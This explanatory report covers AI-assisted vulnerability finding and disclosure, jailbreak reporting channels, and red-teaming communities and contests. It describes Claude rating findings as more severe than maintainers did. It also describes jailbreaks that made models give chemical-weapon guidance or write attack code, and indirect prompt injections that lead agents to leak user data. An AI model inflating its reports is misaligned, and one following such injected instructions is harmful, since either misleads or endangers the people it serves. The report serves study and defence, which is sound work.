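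Nearly two-thirds of the reports went directly to maintainers without outside review. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that Anthropic sometimes reported bugs directly when maintainers asked it to. By November, Anthropic was also doing so in other circumstances. In those cases, the job of weeding out false positives passes from firms hired by Anthropic to maintainers, who may be volunteers.

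Between May and November, the share of reported findings that maintainers had patched doubled, from 6.1% (97 of 1,596) to 12.4%. But the number without a known patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May: most reports were still within their 90-day window, some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it, and the people fixing bugs were overloaded. The first reason no longer applies to those early reports. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 bugs reported by May, 967 of those bugs would still have had no known patch more than five months later. The true number could be somewhat lower, because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals and may have missed some unannounced fixes.

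Companies working on their own code did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that uses a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to these companies repairing their own software. A company can tell its engineers to spend the week on repairs, but nobody can do that for most open-source projects. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design patches.

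### Why VulnCheck counts fewer fixes

Anthropic also publishes a ledger of the findings it has reported or plans to report. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reviewed the ledger for the security company VulnCheck in early September and counted 202 fixed findings, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421.

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice of denominator. Garrity divided the 202 fixes by all 26,153 candidates found by then and got 0.8%. That shows how few of the models' candidates had led to a recorded fix, but maintainers cannot fix bugs that nobody has told them about. The share of reported findings that were fixed is a better measure of how maintainers are coping.

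The different counts of fixes are harder to explain. In November Infosecurity Magazine reported a newer VulnCheck count of 217 ledger entries marked fixed and 4,866 others reported to maintainers. These add up to 5,083, almost the same as Anthropic's total of 5,087 reported findings, so the two sides disagree only on how many of those findings had been fixed.

A delay in the ledger could explain part of this. Anthropic names the affected project only when the disclosure window closes, usually around 45 days after a patch. Garrity could sort all 202 fixed findings by project, which suggests that the public entry changes to "fixed" only then. But the windows for the 421 patches counted by early September should have closed by November, so there must also be another cause. Garrity suspected that AI had helped to produce the ledger and that people had not checked it enough.

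He also questioned Anthropic's rate of valid findings, then 91.4%, because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones. The two figures are compatible because, according to *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic withdraws an entry if the bug was already known or if an edit to the details has produced a new entry, and neither makes the finding invalid. Duplicates were still a problem, and in November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after finding that many of its reports described bugs it had already reported.

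Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. Of the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. Maintainers use these ratings to decide what to read first, so inflated ones make triage harder. Similarly, Mythos Preview's report on curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but the maintainers accepted only one, of low severity. However, curl is an unusually hard test because earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes.

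### Proving that a finding exists without revealing it

Most entries in the ledger reveal almost nothing about the bug. The entry dated 1 November, for instance, shows only a date, a status and a string of characters beginning 7a7d464d009b. That string is a *hash*, the output of a mathematical function that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash, or to create a second file with the same hash.

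Anthropic writes up each finding in a file with a standard layout, including the project, a description and the steps to reproduce the bug. It then publishes the file's SHA-3-512 hash. When the disclosure window closes, it publishes the file too, so anyone can compute the file's hash and compare it with the one posted earlier. If they match, Anthropic must have had exactly that file when it posted the hash. An attacker cannot learn much from the hash by guessing what the file says, because a guess would have to match the whole file exactly.

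The ledger's hashes offer limited proof. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash was calculated. Checking that date requires an independent copy of the ledger from that time, and by September Anthropic had updated the ledger in bulk only twice. A matching hash also doesn't prove that the bug is real or that Anthropic found it first. But hashes stay in the ledger even when Anthropic withdraws a finding, so the company cannot quietly delete its mistakes.

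Hashes of bug reports cannot help finders avoid duplicating one another's work. AISLE reported a memory error in OpenSSL on 6 January 2026, and Anthropic reported the same error on 10 March. The two reports used different words, so their hashes would not have matched. Somebody had to read both reports to see that they described the same bug.

### The dispute over embargoes

Filippo Valsorda used to lead the security team for Google's programming language Go. He taught new members that they could ignore an ordinary bug report but never a vulnerability report, because the person sending it was giving the project two scarce things, an insight into its code and time to act on it in private. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that neither is scarce now. Maintainers and attackers can both get the insight by running a model themselves, so a finder's silence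 protects much less. Valsorda had recently thought that curl's month off went too far, but while writing the essay he found that he had no argument left against it.

Torvalds had made the same point in May about the kernel's private list. The point is strongest for bugs that ordinary tools find easily. AISLE and Anthropic reported the OpenSSL error 63 days apart, although Anthropic may have found it well before reporting it. If attackers had also needed that long to find it, an embargo would have protected users for those two months. Valsorda concedes in a footnote that not quite everyone can run models this good, and expects the freely downloadable ones to catch up in another one to three months.

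Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, publicly shared a patch for a security problem in an OCaml project so that it could be discussed. Within about ten minutes, his website was receiving requests that tried to exploit that kind of flaw, according to the account quoted by Willison (2026). He concluded that automated systems were watching public code for hints. Websites receive random probes of this kind all the time, so the timing is the main evidence from this incident. But Madhavapeddy also tested the idea himself, and *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) reports that his own AI agents found the exploit from a rough idea of what the bug was about.

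Madhavapeddy (2026) says this "throws security embargoes out the window". His experience is at least as much of a problem for the kernel's procedure. If a hint is enough to work out the attack, posting a fix without describing the attack gives users little protection while they wait for an update. Linux developers had already seen something similar in the spring, when one of them told a closed list how serious a bug was and quietly fixed it in public. An outsider noticed the change, worked out what it meant and published it. Embargoes that allow public work on a fix are the most vulnerable. Keeping the whole repair secret until release could still work if nobody else finds the bug.

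But complete secrecy is hard on maintainers, especially volunteers. In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Bressers (2026) says that during an embargo a maintainer gives up the public code repository, the automated tests that run on it, and help from the wider community. The maintainer also has to remember who knows what about each bug. Bressers thinks most leaks happen because somebody forgets a step.

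He was writing in support of a rule that curl had just announced, under which finders report low- and medium-severity problems in its public bug tracker and use the private route only for worse ones. As of May, curl's last high-severity vulnerability dated from October 2023 and every one found since had been low or medium, so the rule should make nearly all reports public. The rule depends on finders rating their bugs correctly, however, and AI ratings tend to be too high. If finders trust those ratings, many reports will still arrive privately.

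Companies that supply open-source software to businesses are less willing to give up embargoes. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, argues that publishing a severe flaw before a patch exists leaves users defenceless. Writing for the company, Fox (2026) adds in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that AI's speed does not remove the need for a process based on human trust.

Defenders also use an embargo to prepare. In November the security company Semgrep used advance notice of a serious vulnerability to add protections to its product and write warnings for customers. Another firm published about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch. *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn't Security Research. It's Marketing Bullshit* (Space Rogue, 2026), a post by a Semgrep employee, warned that people remember who can't be trusted. Being left out of the next embargo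 is a penalty for a security company that depends on early notice, but it would not worry an anonymous finder with an AI tool.

On 19 August, researchers at the security company Wiz, with the help of two AI models, found a severe flaw in PHP, the programming language behind WordPress and Drupal. They soon confirmed that an attacker could use it to take control of sites built on either system without logging in. They reported it on 24 August. PHP's maintainers acknowledged the report four weeks later and released a patch on 21 October, 58 days after the report, according to the timeline quoted by Willison (2026). Publishing the details in August might have led to a quicker fix, but it would also have told attackers how to break into a very large number of websites before a patch was available.

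The kernel still accepts urgent bug reports privately, and curl still does so for severe bugs. The default has changed only for other bugs, where the case for openness is strong. An embargo on a minor bug takes maintainers nearly as much work as one on a critical bug, but it protects users from much less harm.

### Who sorts the reports, and who pays

On 25 June 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, launched a shared response called Akrites. Its 19 founding members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Red Hat and JPMorganChase. Members contribute money or engineers, and Alpha-Omega, a fund within the foundation, provides the first funding. The Linux Foundation's announcement (2026) gave no amounts.

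Akrites is meant to be a clearinghouse that also fixes bugs. A shared team checks findings, works on fixes with each project's maintainers and handles disclosure under one set of rules. Fixes go back to the original project on the maintainers' terms. If an important package has no active maintainer, Akrites promises to act as "maintainer of last resort". This could matter a great deal, since bug reports about such packages achieve nothing if nobody reads them.

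Akrites also depends on keeping its findings confidential. It promises to help operators of critical infrastructure install patches before attackers can target them, which may require telling some banks and telephone companies early. Several banks and telephone companies are members. Deciding whom to include was also a problem for the Spectre and Meltdown embargo.

Red Hat also has its own response, Lightwell. *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) reported that by October the project had dealt with 400 vulnerabilities and its clearinghouse was open to all Red Hat customers. This number is hard to compare with the 629 patches on Anthropic's dashboard, because a company can fix the version it supplies to its customers without fixing the original project.

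A pilot by GitHub and Microsoft focused on sorting findings, and cut thousands of them down to 99 checked reports. For a maintainer, that may help more than another scanner. OpenAI's programme, Patch the Planet, pairs its models with experts who help maintainers confirm and fix bugs. Expert help can still add to their backlog at first. In June an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on curl and gave its maintainers a list of 22 issues. A week later, the maintainers were treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

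With so many schemes, organisations may end up duplicating each other's work, which is the problem the schemes were meant to solve. The Linux Foundation justified Akrites by saying that separate organisations had been working on the same bugs, sometimes shipping conflicting patches or overwhelming maintainers with duplicate reports. Yet Red Hat, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all belong to Akrites while running or funding other efforts. CERT/CC already coordinates disclosure, and the US government has started its own effort, Gold Eagle. When Akrites launched, one founding member, the security company RapidFort, warned against fragmenting open source "behind proprietary walls".

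Supporters reply that the work needs more people than any one organisation has, and that Akrites gives organisations a single place to meet. Akrites has also promised to coordinate with government efforts. Red Hat says its role in Akrites is to fix the original projects, which is a different job from supplying patched software to customers. The distinction is fair, but it works only if the schemes compare their findings before they contact anyone. CERT/CC does not maintain abandoned software. A good test of Akrites would be whether a maintainer gets one report when three of its members find the same bug.

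None of this necessarily pays the people who already do the work. curl has active maintainers, so it doesn't need a maintainer of last resort. It belongs to no company or umbrella organisation, and support contracts pay some of its developers to work full time. In May, Stenberg asked more companies that build products on curl to buy these contracts so the project could hire more people. He did not expect many to do so, and wrote that he sometimes envied projects whose bugs had caused a disaster, because some of them got funding afterwards.

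## Jailbreak reporting: why there is no agreed place to send a finding

Someone who finds a bug in curl knows where to report it, though an answer may take weeks. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the AI safety non-profit MATS, had a universal jailbreak for a model made by xAI, the company now called SpaceXAI. The company's bug bounty excluded problems with model behaviour and gave an email address for them instead. Barton-Cooper emailed that address with screenshots, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

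### What a finder can do today

Suppose the jailbreak also works on models from several other labs. Posting it online would warn all of them at once, but it would give anyone who wanted weapon instructions a working method before any lab had a fix. The more careful option is to tell each lab privately. The table shows the main reporting routes as of August 2026, based on Anthropic's own policies, the survey behind FLARE-AI, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave's essay on what happened with xAI.

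| Lab | Type of finding | Route | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cyberattack help from Claude Fable 5 | Public programme on HackerOne | No secrecy contract, no payment |
| Anthropic | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Bounty for accepted applicants | Secrecy contract |
| Anthropic | Any jailbreak | Email address | Outside the scope of the public bug bounty |
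| OpenAI | Help with the same kinds of weapons | Bounty for accepted applicants | Secrecy contract |
| OpenAI | Harmful content in general | Web form | No stated process for sharing or publishing reports |
| Google | Harmful content in general | Feedback button or legal complaint form | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | Any problem with model behaviour | Email address | None stated |
| Meta | Any jailbreak | None specific to jailbreaks | Outside the scope of its vulnerability programme |

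Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a researcher outside the bounty programs has nowhere safe to send a weapons-related jailbreak. That slightly overstates the problem at Anthropic, which invites anyone to email it about jailbreaks. In its bug bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to sue researchers who follow the rules. But the policy excludes jailbreaks, so a person who emails one cannot be sure that either promise applies. Even for ordinary software flaws, Anthropic has "sole determination" over whether a researcher acted in good faith.

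Telling the other labs is also awkward. Anthropic says in its policy that researchers may report similar vulnerabilities to other organisations and that it will never try to stop them, but it also asks them not to mention a vulnerability to any third party until it confirms in writing that they may. An older policy, which Anthropic (2026) closed in May, told finders more clearly to "submit separate reports to each affected organization", but still left them to do all the work. A conscientious researcher might want to notify a dozen organisations, and filling in their forms could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

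### FLARE-AI: one form for many recipients

Before building FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. Four belonged to AI developers (two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google). The rest belonged to coordinators such as CERT/CC, databases of AI incidents, and other bodies that collect or plan to collect reports. Their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Nine offered some way to make a report public, and eight had a process for sharing it with others. Three of those eight belonged to AI developers, but the researchers found little evidence that developers pass reports to their competitors in practice.

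A short form is easier to finish, but it can leave out information the recipient needs. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several versions and is available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. A lab needs to know which of these the finder used, yet most forms asked only for the model's name. Only CERT/CC's form and Google's asked whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, which affects how quickly a lab has to act. Among the 49 people from 32 organisations whom the researchers consulted, finders wanted fewer questions and recipients wanted more.

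FLARE-AI shows people only the questions that apply to them. A finder first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the flaw involves such material, the finder gets directions to the proper authorities and cannot submit the material, because possessing it can be a crime. Everyone else fills in six required fields and can add detail in up to 30.

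The software then turns the answers into a standard file that other programs can read. It uses the named model and the type of flaw to suggest recipients, such as the developer, a coordinator and an incident database. The finder can change that list before sending the file, and the software can convert the file into each recipient's format. By default it stores no copy, since a central collection of unfixed jailbreaks would be an obvious target for theft.

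Few organisations accept these reports so far. When FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues described it as a demo that delivered reports only to "a few organizations" that had agreed to take them. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* identifies one of them, the university's own CERT/CC. Its staff review each report and arrange disclosure with the affected companies if they think it is warranted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but that doesn't commit them to answering the reports they receive through it.

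The researcher with the cross-lab jailbreak would therefore benefit, because CERT/CC has decades of practice contacting many vendors about one flaw. But wider sharing makes leaks more likely, which is why Project Zero avoids it by default. Security researchers who tried FLARE-AI's prototypes also warned that people could flood it with near-copies of one finding that differ only in a few words of the prompt, a problem familiar from the Linux list.

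### Secrecy contracts and labs that grade themselves

A finder who wants to be paid must accept more conditions. The weapons bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic are open only to approved applicants, who must sign a nondisclosure agreement. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic forbids participants to reveal their findings to outsiders without its permission, even after it has fixed the problem. OpenAI's nondisclosure terms cover every prompt, answer, finding and message.

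Unlike an embargo, these contracts have no end date. A researcher who has signed away the right to publish cannot pressure a lab as Project Zero does, so the lab can take as long as it likes to fix the problem. It is also unclear whether a participant may warn a second lab about a jailbreak that works on both labs' models. The contracts may therefore keep the jailbreaks that are dangerous across the most models from companies that need to know about them.

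Barton-Cooper and Gleave's other main complaint is that each lab decides how serious a finding is, often by private criteria. A lab that advertises how well its model withstands attack has a reason to rate findings as less serious. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release and has personal contacts at others. He and Barton-Cooper report that labs listen to FAR.AI but still dispute the severity of its findings, set their own schedules for fixes and never guarantee that they will act.

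Both men find jailbreaks professionally and would benefit from better-paid and more open programmes. Their account of how labs treat findings is one side of a dispute, and an outsider cannot check a severity rating without seeing the jailbreak, which is a good argument for an independent grader. They propose that labs publish their criteria, let an outside expert hear appeals, require senior managers to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and publish how often they overrule the expert.

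Their explanation for why some reports go unanswered is more speculative. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company may avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help someone prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this gives labs a reason to ignore jailbreak reports. It may, but a lab with too few staff to answer reports would look the same from outside. Ignoring a report is also a doubtful legal strategy, since the sender keeps a copy.

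### Why labs want secrecy, and why Google wants no programme at all

The labs have a serious argument for secrecy. Somebody who learns of a jailbreak before it is fixed can use it to extract dangerous information, which no later fix can take back. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can design explosives and plan attacks. Some participants also see systems that are not yet public. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic asked researchers to attack safeguards it had not yet released.

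These reasons justify hiding the prompt and the harmful answer, but they are less convincing for keeping a jailbreak's existence secret years after it was fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let contracts keep prompts and outputs confidential while allowing researchers to describe their work in general terms once a fix is in place or an agreed period has passed. They would also let researchers tell governments and other affected labs.

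Google rejects the idea of a disclosure programme for jailbreaks. It says that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and relies on the reporting tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form explaining why the content is illegal. Neither has a place to describe the method that produced the answer, so Google may learn about a bad answer without learning how to prevent similar ones.

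Google's argument gets some support from one of its critics, whose research found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models tested. If a model has hundreds of weaknesses, fixing them one report at a time may do little for safety, and a programme that rewards each report could create endless work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. In that case, a few good reports would be far more useful than their number suggests. Even if Google is right about how long a full solution takes, its security staff would still benefit from knowing which methods work now.

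### What became of the 2025 proposals

A plan for fixing much of this already existed. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which had 34 authors from security, machine learning, law and other fields, proposed standard flaw reports and rules of conduct for the researchers who file them. It asked companies to run disclosure programmes that cover all kinds of flaws and protect researchers through a safe harbour. It also proposed shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone affected, which Longpre and Appel called a Disclosure Coordination Center.

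The standard report has made the most progress, since FLARE-AI provides one that anyone can use. It is still unknown whether labs will prefer it to their own forms.

Companies have widened their programmes piece by piece. OpenAI now runs a public bounty for safety problems that do not count as security vulnerabilities, such as an AI agent taking forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, according to SecurityWeek. For weapons-related jailbreaks, however, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still found only the bounty with a secrecy contract.

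Safe harbour remains patchy, since a promise that covers only "vulnerabilities" may not protect someone who tests for harmful answers. Some evaluators are trying to encourage labs to offer it. Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, normally warns a developer before publishing a serious security flaw. But its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in August 2026, says Transluce may give no warning to developers that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbour, or that have a record of retaliating against researchers. This gives labs that want advance notice a modest incentive to offer safe harbour, since it matters only to those whose flaws Transluce is likely to find.

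Nobody has created a coordination centre for AI with the backing of the main labs. CERT/CC does part of the job through FLARE-AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has brokered an agreement for its members to share such information, but the public does not know how much they use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a new body that would also grade findings, pay finders from a fund supported by the labs, and publish how long each lab takes to fix its models. Labs might agree more readily to shared intake of reports than to published repair times, which would let customers compare labs.

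### How a government order led to an open channel

In June 2026 a single jailbreak report led to the withdrawal of two of the world's most capable models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and given Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack.

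The US government learned of the report and imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. Officials feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models and use them for attacks, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The order barred foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

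Anthropic complied but disagreed. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* quotes the company's description of the finding as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. The two sides also had no shared way to rate a jailbreak's severity, so they could agree on what the model had done and still disagree about whether it justified a shutdown.

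The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an extra safeguard. When Anthropic announced this, it also opened a HackerOne channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement. People who report a jailbreak may tell other affected vendors, and may publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. They aren't paid, although Anthropic had previously written that without well-paid legitimate channels, people might be tempted to sell jailbreaks on the black market.

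### The severity scale

Anthropic also began drafting a shared severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The early version that Anthropic published in July, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores four things:

- *Capability gain*: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
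- *Breadth*: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- *Ease of weaponization*: how little skill and effort someone who knows the method needs to turn it into an attack.
- *Discoverability*: how easily an attacker could find or obtain the method.

If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise, the four scores add up to a provisional level, which the assessor can raise, for example if no quick fix exists, but cannot lower. A lab therefore can't explain away an embarrassing score after calculating it, though it can still give low marks on the four questions.

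The scale compares a jailbreak with existing tools, so the same behaviour can score differently at different times. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have scored high. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

By the same reasoning, the Amazon finding would score at or near zero if Anthropic's tests were right. Measuring the added danger is sensible, but Anthropic proposed this measure just after a damaging dispute in which the measure favoured its own side. The comparison could also understate the danger of a jailbreak that works across the industry. If each lab counts its rivals' models as tools that attackers already have, each can conclude that its own model adds little, even though attackers would gain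 a lot from all of them together. An independent grader could assess the combined effect.

### Norms that form under pressure

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the cyber channel is open and the weapons programme is closed because of outside pressure, not because one risk is worse. The timing supports them. Anthropic announced the channel in the same post as the end of the controls, when it had strong reasons to reassure the government. Bove notes that the company was preparing to go public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Investors would worry that officials might switch off its main products again.

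But pressure may not be the whole explanation. Security researchers already expect to publish their findings, and defenders can often use what they learn from a cyber jailbreak, whereas instructions for a biological weapon help far fewer defenders. A lab could reasonably want tighter secrecy for biology even if no government had intervened over cyber. That would not explain why the secrecy should be permanent or why other labs should not be told about the problem.

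The episode resembles the start of software disclosure, when DARPA set up CERT/CC within weeks of the Morris worm. A crisis can settle in days what years of proposals have not, but it tends to settle only the problem that caused it. The new channel covered one type of misuse of one company's model, so it didn't help researchers who had found a biological jailbreak, or a cyber jailbreak for another lab's model.

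A lab that has seen a rival lose its best product over a disputed finding has more reason to keep quiet about jailbreaks of its own models. Anthropic has instead promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response. That promise is voluntary, but Anthropic says such rules should become law and apply equally to all frontier developers.

### Why the software rules fit badly

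A deadline for fixing a software bug depends on people being able to tell whether the bug is fixed. Project Zero found this hard with ordinary programs, and it is harder with language models because the same prompt can fail nine times and work on the tenth. Anthropic responded to the Amazon finding with a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped the reported method in more than 99% of cases. Whether that counts as a fix depends on the remaining cases, in which, according to Anthropic, attackers get too little detail to be useful. If a jailbreak produced weapon instructions, an attacker who could keep trying might need only one success.

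The repair also had a drawback that most software patches do not, because the classifier blocks more harmless requests during everyday programming. A lab therefore has to decide how much to inconvenience millions of users to stop a rare misuse, and a finder who sets a deadline pushes it to decide quickly. Google's talk of long-term work seems a fair description of making models robust in general, but it is a less persuasive reason to refuse reports, since Anthropic blocked one specific method in under three weeks.

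Hosted models are in one respect easier to protect than software that users install. The lab can update its own servers without waiting for users to install anything. Attackers also can't compare the old and new code to find the flaw, as they can with an open-source patch. But researchers can't inspect the change either. They may see only that a prompt has stopped working, and Longpre and colleagues point out that users often can't tell which version of a hosted system they are using.

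Agreeing on severity takes expertise that many finders lack. A programmer can show that a bug crashes a server, but someone who is not a chemist cannot easily tell whether a model's recipe for a nerve agent would work, and nobody should test it by following the recipe. Labs can dismiss such a finding as inaccurate, and the finder can do little to respond without showing the model's answer to an outside specialist, which a nondisclosure agreement may forbid.

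When a jailbreak affects every vendor, somebody also has to decide when all of them have had enough time to respond. Labs with different safeguards will need different amounts of time. If the finder waits for the slowest lab, the others have no deadline, but if the finder publishes when the fastest is ready, users of the rest are exposed. In the Kaminsky case, a small group agreed on one fix and one release date, whereas AI labs would have to make separate repairs to systems they keep secret from one another.

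Transluce treats universal jailbreaks, and the most serious jailbreaks for cyber or biological misuse, much like software vulnerabilities when a specific fix is feasible. It tells the developer first, may warn other developers whose systems could share the flaw, and generally publishes within 60 days. For behaviour such as flattery or manipulation, it decides how to disclose case by case. A developer may have no known way to fix such behaviour, and publishing it could help people choose a safer product without helping attackers much.

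Even 60 days is longer than Anthropic now aims to wait before sharing details of flaws it finds in other people's software. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets targets of 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest. Participants in Anthropic's weapons bounty may have to stay silent permanently. Some of that difference reflects the danger of the material, but it would be easier to defend if Anthropic gave participants a date after which they could at least say that they had found something.

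No disclosure date would work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can release a safer version but cannot recall the copies people already have. Transluce therefore allows itself to withhold dangerous details indefinitely when a patch is not feasible. In such cases, the finder may have nobody to report to who could fix the problem.

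## Red-teaming communities: from online hobbyists to prize competitions

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people who got it to break its rules mostly posted screenshots on Twitter and Reddit. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models in this way, beginning with those most active in the online discussions. The interviewees included research scientists, a game designer, a student and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, so they describe how these groups began, when the targets were simple chatbots.

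### What the hobbyists shared

Most of the 28 people attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one of them said. Many were also worried about what companies were releasing. One wanted people to see that these systems broke down immediately against a clever opponent, whatever OpenAI's chief executive believed. Others did it for work or hoped it would lead to a job.

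Red-teamers learned by copying and changing one another's prompts. One participant estimated that the active core was about a dozen people on Twitter, who traded ideas in group chats. Others met on Reddit, Discord and Slack. Even professionals relied on this material. One recalled that their team had begun with an academic framework, then started over with what Twitter users had been doing for months.

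Participants were careful to credit others. A blogger who had collected many examples insisted in an interview that most were other people's work. They also published freely, and only one participant remembered being criticised for publicising jailbreaks, and only once. This practice was close to the full disclosure of the Bugtraq years. Developers read the posts and blocked some methods from one week to the next, but until then anyone could use them. Several participants thought the stakes were low, at least for offensive language, and one argued that a chatbot's rudeness hardly matters when only the user can see the answer.

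The interviews probably make the community look more open than it was. Inie and colleagues recruited people who posted in public, so they were unlikely to include anyone who kept jailbreaks private or sold them. The sharing was also disorderly, as most participants kept no systematic record of their prompts or the models' answers, although many thought they should. A newcomer could find hundreds of screenshots without learning which methods still worked, or on which models.

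### The DEF CON exercise of 2023

Public events gave these scattered efforts a common target. In August 2023, at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas, a volunteer group called the AI Village and its partners ran the first Generative Red Team exercise, with support from the White House. In 50-minute sessions on shared laptops, 2,244 people attacked eight language models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, without knowing which was which. The organisers set 21 challenges on subjects including security, misinformation and human rights, and awarded points for successes. They also brought in community-college students to widen the range of people looking for problems.

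The participants produced more than 17,000 conversations. The companies had months to study the results before the organisers published a report and a dataset in 2024. One conclusion was that ordinary users can bring out false or biased answers by accident, a problem that companies can't patch like a software bug. The report did not rank the companies, so it put little pressure on any one of them to improve.

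The second exercise, in 2024, tied findings more closely to a response by sending them to people who could act on them, but it covered only one developer's model. Its 495 participants tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and a panel from the institute's safety programme paid for reports that showed a need to correct the model's public documentation.

### From an annual event to a standing contest

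The start-up Gray Swan, founded by computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon, runs a website, the Arena, where people compete for prizes by breaking AI models. According to Gray Swan, its first competition, in September and October 2024, offered $40,000 and drew 631 participants, who made about 100,000 attempts against 25 models. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), chief executive Matt Fredrikson says that clever contestants could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne.

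A contest like this avoids some of the problems with reporting jailbreaks elsewhere. The organiser sets up models for people to attack, every finding goes to the same place, and the best ones win money.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes the best-documented Arena competition. An *indirect prompt injection* is an instruction hidden in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone, such as an email or a web page. If the agent follows the instruction, it may leak the user's data or damage their files. The competition ran for three weeks with a prize pool of $40,000, and its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

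The organisers wrote 41 scenarios, used four in a trial round and reported results for the other 37. Each scenario set out the user's task, the text the attacker controlled and the harmful action the attacker had to make the agent take. The organisers also chose the models and the rule for success. Participants chose which scenario to work on, which model to attack, what to write and when to give up.

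To stop people from targeting a particular company, the website gave each model a random name that differed from one participant to the next. It listed the models alphabetically by these names and selected the first by default, so the default model was effectively random too.

### Judging 272,000 attempts

Participants could try an attack, read the agent's reply and revise the text as often as they liked. They asked for a verdict only when they thought an attack had worked. After removing exact duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 requests for a verdict and 8,648 successes.

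In most scenarios an attack had to pass two judges. An ordinary program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI model scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. One criterion was always whether the answer kept the attack hidden from the user, because a user who sees a warning can still step in. The AI judge was not given the attacker's text. The organisers took its pass mark of 7 from earlier competitions without checking it against data from this one. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the AI judge.

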